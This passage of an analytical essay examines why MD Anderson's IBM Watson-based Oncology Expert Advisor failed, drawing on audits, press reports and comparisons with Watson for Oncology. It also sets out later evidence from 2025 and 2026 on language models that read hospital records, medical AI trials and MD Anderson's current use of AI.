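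Low, a Malaysian financier, later became the central figure in the scandal over 1MDB, Malaysia's state investment fund. In July 2016 the US Department of Justice went to court to seize assets that it said he and others had bought with money stolen from the fund. In 2018 US prosecutors charged him with conspiring to launder billions of dollars from 1MDB and to bribe officials, and Malaysia also charged him. He denied wrongdoing. The Justice Department's case became public about six weeks before IBM ended its support for the OEA project, although Dinsmore writes that the allegations surfaced after the project had collapsed.

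### DePinho's resignation

In February 2017, after the audit came out, DePinho still defended the project, praising its "pioneering accomplishments" in a message to staff that explained the pause. He resigned as president of MD Anderson in March.

CIO magazine, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the fallout from the OEA had prompted the resignation of MD Anderson's president, Ronald DePinho. The Medical Republic reports that he admitted a failure of management. A connection is plausible, since he resigned within weeks of a report that criticised a project led by his wife.

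But DePinho and Chin had faced criticism for years over other matters, as Ars Technica recounts. In 2012 a state cancer agency awarded $20 million, without scientific review, to a business incubator in which Chin was involved. The agency later withdrew the grant, and the affair led to resignations and a law overhauling the agency. In 2013, when budgets were tight, Chin drew complaints over an office renovation that some people estimated at about $2 million. Critics also objected to DePinho's ties to drug companies. The couple had founded two companies, and Dinsmore quotes a complaint from MD Anderson's faculty about the money the couple had made and the waivers that allowed the hospital to test one company's drugs.

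*IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reports that MD Anderson blamed the introduction of Epic for $405 million in higher expenses and lost patient revenue, more than six times what it had paid for the OEA.

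## Explanations of the failure and the later evidence, 2017 to 2026

The people closest to the OEA disagreed about why it never reached patients. IBM and Chin maintained that it worked. DePinho said it needed a better commercial plan. Later in 2017 Chin told the health news site STAT about several practical obstacles. Dinsmore has since blamed poor leadership and a product that nobody wanted.

### The claim that the system worked

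After the audit came out, Chin told Xconomy that the OEA was "a success technically" and could "deliver what we designed it to do." IBM went further and said that MD Anderson could probably have put it into use.

There is a good case for this view. The OEA had done well at suggesting treatments and trials for past patients, and connecting it to Epic and updating its information would have been fairly ordinary work.

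But its treatment histories were poor, and IBM's agreement prohibited even research on patients, so MD Anderson had no finished product to reject. Chin had also left before the lung cancer pilot ended, so her verdict is most reliable for the leukemia version.

### The missing commercial plan

DePinho told staff that the pause would give the hospital time to plan a system "to aid other cancer care teams". This makes some financial sense, because without paying customers elsewhere, MD Anderson would have had to cover IBM's monthly fee for a working system by itself.

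However, MD Anderson had already paid PwC heavily for business planning. If it still had no mature plan after that, the reason needs explaining. A better plan also would not have connected the software to Epic. The hospital's invitation for new bids suggests some doubt about the existing technology, though after the audit MD Anderson also had good reason to show that it could buy competitively.

### Chin's practical obstacles

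Chin gave her most detailed account in STAT's 2017 investigation, which Scientific American ran in full as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. She said that teaching a machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought" because of the acronyms, mistakes and personal writing styles. Her team spent countless hours on the task.

Dinsmore doubts that messy records stopped the project. He argues that the team, which had worked with them for months, would not have asked to add five more leukemias if the problem had been insurmountable. But the request only shows that the team was optimistic. The weak scores for treatment histories, which the team published in 2018, are better evidence of how much remained unsolved.

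Chin also had trouble fitting the OEA into clinical work. The team had to decide how to test the safety of a digital adviser, how to comply with regulations and where the tool belonged in a doctor's or nurse's day. Dinsmore replies that people should ask such questions before they invest, and that a team with only a prototype could have considered them only in theory. He is right that the questions should come before the investment, but he underrates the internal pilots, which gave the team some practical experience.

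Chin considered the lack of data from other institutions the decisive obstacle. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many, she said, when the aim is to find subgroups who respond to a drug or suffer a particular side effect. A shortage of data limits research into new patterns, but it explains much less about the failure to deploy an adviser, because passing on what Houston's specialists already knew did not require new discoveries. MD Anderson had also planned to collect data from partner hospitals, so the shortage arose partly because the pilots never took place.

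### Leadership and demand

Dinsmore argues that MD Anderson started with Watson and then tried to work out what to do with it. He thinks Chin, a medical researcher with no evident background in AI or IT projects, should have sponsored the work and left daily management to someone who knew the university's IT policies and had the power to say no. He also thinks the team should have found out whether other hospitals wanted an adviser before building one, and assessed the risk that the records would be hard to read.

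The audit and the project's repeated changes of target support much of this. Bad paperwork did not cause the program to misread doctors' notes, but a strong manager might have insisted on solving that problem for one disease before adding others.

Dinsmore's claim that the OEA failed "because nobody wanted it" is weaker. It rests largely on Chin's remark to the auditors that possible partner hospitals lacked interest, but those hospitals had no finished product to judge. Dinsmore's suggestion that the OEA failed their security reviews is a guess.

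Most of these explanations are compatible. If the OEA read records unreliably, it would have been hard to offer to partners, and without partners there could be no convincing commercial plan. Weak management would have let these problems continue for years. Chin's claim of technical success is consistent with her list of obstacles if she meant the tests on past cases. The exception is IBM's claim that the system was nearly ready for use, which conflicts with the company's own agreement.

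Dividing the blame between the managers and the technology is harder. IBM's other cancer adviser is useful evidence because MD Anderson did not manage it.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology did reach the market. By 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, according to Scientific American, and IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient. The way MD Anderson managed the Oncology Expert Advisor project cannot explain the troubles that Watson for Oncology ran into.

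A couple of dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors told the program which treatments to recommend for which patients. It searched the literature for studies to support their recommendations, and displayed the preferred treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. STAT's reporters watched the doctors train it on bladder cancer. There was little evidence for any treatment for patients whose disease had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but the doctors still had to decide which treatments to mark green, orange or red.

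Hospitals could avoid the OEA's hardest task by typing in each patient's details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of only two American hospitals that had adopted the product, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week doing this. Linking the product to a hospital's records was possible but expensive.

Watson for Oncology was also difficult to keep current. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, told STAT that "it's been a struggle to update". He gave the example of a single conference presentation that changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in South Korea switched to newer colorectal cancer drugs when national insurance began to pay for them, but Watson for Oncology went on recommending older chemotherapy. Its agreement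 with the doctors on metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

Their review covers 26 studies of the product and reports agreement with doctors ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%, though one of its tables lists a lower figure, 11.9%, for stomach cancer in China. These extremes come from small groups: 42 patients for the 11.9%, 95 South Korean breast cancer patients for the 23.2% and 24 women with ovarian cancer for the 95.83%. Much of the disagreement had little to do with medical judgement, because some recommended drugs were not approved in China and insurance did not cover others.

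Reported agreement also depends on which options researchers count. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) had full data on 1,738 cases. The doctors' choice matched a green option in 55% of them and an orange one in another 29%. Agreement for the same patients is therefore 84% if both colors count, but 55% if only green does.

High agreement does not prove that the product was useful, because doctors who can't judge the advice will follow bad recommendations as readily as good ones. A Danish hospital decided against buying it after its doctors agreed with about 33% of the recommendations. But at a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed them almost every time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. The product may well have helped there, and its role was close to the one Chin wanted the OEA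 to have for community doctors.

An American breast cancer study included in Wu and colleagues' review raises the same problem. Breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson for Oncology 80.8% of the time, whether or not they had seen its advice. Among blood cancer specialists, agreement rose from 60.7% to 88.5% after they saw the advice, which they may have learned from or simply deferred to.

Few of the studies looked at what happened to patients. In one, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched the program's advice lived 30 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. The advice may not explain the difference, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is old, frail or very ill, and such patients tend to die sooner anyway.

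IBM had described health care to STAT as a $200 billion market. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The sale ended IBM's main effort in medicine, but it does not clearly show that Watson's cancer advice was poor, because much of that business came from companies IBM had bought.

STAT also reported in 2018 that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment advice from Watson for Oncology. Those reports are not evidence about the OEA, because different doctors at different hospitals trained the two systems, although both used IBM's technology, and IBM told STAT that Chin's work was separate.

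The comparison with Watson for Oncology supports Chin's account of the practical obstacles. MD Anderson's managers had no role in that product, yet it was also hard to connect it to records, keep it current with new treatments and show that it had a benefit. The comparison does not excuse those managers, because Watson for Oncology at least reached other hospitals. It also does not show whether the task or IBM's technology caused the difficulty, but newer systems can help to answer that question.

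### Reading records with language models

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have made records much easier for software to read. A current model can follow written instructions without the specially prepared training cases that the OEA needed.

Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, tested a Microsoft program that writes patient histories for molecular tumour boards, meetings at which specialists use genetic tests to help discuss treatment. They compared its summaries for 71 patients with summaries based on the clinicians' own. The program included 94% of the most important facts if partial matches count. Under a stricter rule its recall was 0.84, up from 0.66 with generic instructions. The gain came from telling it to put events in date order and focus on what tumour boards need.

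The test was easier than use in a working hospital would be. The team removed facts that did not appear in the exported records, which left about 75% of the facts in the clinicians' summaries. Another language model scored the results, and its decisions on whether facts matched agreed with human judgement 88% of the time. The program wrote far more than the clinicians did, which lowered its precision to 0.45, though the notes supported 96% of its statements. These figures can't be compared directly with the OEA's scores, because the two tests counted different things. But the program's errors included events placed at the wrong time, which was also the OEA's weakness.

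Duke University's health system has stronger evidence from real work with Scout, a program that answers questions about a patient's record and links each statement to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout cut task time by 37.6% in a randomised trial across seven specialties. Its answers were no less accurate and were more complete, and none of the 187 statements checked were invented. The links remove part of the difficulty that doctors had with the OEA's case summaries, because a doctor can check a suspicious entry with a click, but they help less when an entry is missing.

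The obstacle that took up so much of Chin's time is now much smaller. But Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so it is not a new OEA.

### Integration and upkeep

Scout works inside Epic, which the OEA was never connected to. Duke's security review ran from January to early April 2026, and in July Duke offered Scout to 8,306 staff accounts after a roughly 11-minute course. In the next 29 days, 1,768 people used it for the first time. The typical computing cost per task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.09 in September.

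Duke's three-month review supports Dinsmore's view that thirty months should have been enough for the OEA's partners. But the comparison is imperfect because Duke was reviewing its own program, while the OEA's partners would have had to send patient data to someone else's cloud storage.

Other hospitals have made similar connections, and hospitals can increasingly buy the link that MD Anderson would have had to commission. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside Epic that gained 1,028 users in five months at a European university hospital. *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a connection in September 2026 that lets clinicians query patient records through ChatGPT.

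The Daily Dose, a program at the Mayo Clinic, is closer to the OEA because cancer doctors use it routinely. At five each morning it reads the records of the day's radiotherapy patients and emails each doctor a short summary. For new patients it also searches ClinicalTrials.gov for open trials at Mayo, so nobody has to maintain a separate list.

In *The Daily Dose*, Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the program's 110 users a month after its launch, and 55 replied. Just over half of the respondents used it daily. While 27% thought it saved them at least ten minutes a day, 22% said it saved no time. Users particularly liked it when covering for a colleague, the situation Courtney DiNardo had described when she promoted the OEA in 2013. They complained that summaries could be wrong or leave out critical information, and that the program often suggested trials for which the patient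 did not qualify. The version surveyed used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. However, half the users did not reply, and they may have been less keen on the program.

Connecting AI to a hospital's records has become much easier, but someone still has to notice when a program gets worse, and that has not become easier. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, explains that new treatment guidelines or even different laboratory equipment can make a model's predictions fail. Many cancer centres are not well prepared for this. In a survey described in ACCC's *The AI That's Already Here*, 55% of respondents used AI tools that their organisation had never approved, and only 14% of staff had received formal training for their role.

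### Proof of benefit

Researchers can show that medical AI helps. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women screened for breast cancer. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

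The OEA never had a trial of this kind, and one would have been harder to run than a mammography trial. Reading a mammogram means deciding whether it shows signs of cancer, and later tests usually show whether the reading was right. When a patient's leukemia returns, nobody can find out how she would have done on another drug, so a trial has to compare large groups over years while treatments keep changing.

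This may be one reason why most medical AI is still used for tasks other than treatment decisions. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI in cancer care has mostly been used for narrow diagnostic tasks rather than full treatment decisions.

Most research on language models as treatment advisers still measures agreement with doctors. In Wu and colleagues' review, agreement ranged from 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 on ten breast cancer cases to 93% for two later models on 171 prostate cancer patients. The review's search ended in February 2025, so today's models are considerably better than any of these, but they still have to be tested in trials. Of all the obstacles the OEA faced, the difficulty of proving that treatment advice improves patients' lives has eased least.

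Chin's wish for data from many hospitals has also been only partly met. Scout can include records from outside Duke, but only to answer questions about one patient at a time, and users of The Daily Dose asked for better access to outside records. Chin wanted the data to find new patterns across thousands of patients, which neither program does.

### AI at MD Anderson today

MD Anderson still supports the use of AI. Its president, Peter Pisters, wrote "We must embrace AI" in his slides for the *UT System 2025 AI Symposium in Healthcare*. According to MD Anderson's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated public notice, the hospital uses AI to transcribe medical notes, support clinical decisions, plan treatment and make predictions about patients' health. The notice does not name the systems, so it is unclear from the notice whether any of them recommends cancer drugs as the OEA did.

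According to MD Anderson's *3 things to know about AI and cancer care* (2024), the hospital was testing software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, and was developing tools to predict falls and the length of operations. It was also working on using doctors' notes to match patients to trials, which had been one of the OEA's tasks, this time with data from its current record system. These are smaller jobs than advising on every cancer, and a hospital can check the results of most of them within days or months.

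Caroline Chung, now the hospital's chief data and analytics officer, said in that article that her colleagues ask whether AI is an effective solution to a particular goal, "rather than asking what can we do with AI". Dinsmore found almost exactly this discipline missing from the OEA. In *Dr Chung on Redesigning Clinical Workflows to Get Value From AI*, published in December 2026, Chung says that developers often don't understand how clinics work and that clinics need to redesign their routines around the new tools. Note-taking software is already widely used, but a presentation at her conference session showed that it saves only a small fraction of the time people had hoped for. She added that some apparent technology problems at MD Anderson have turned out to be problems with the process.
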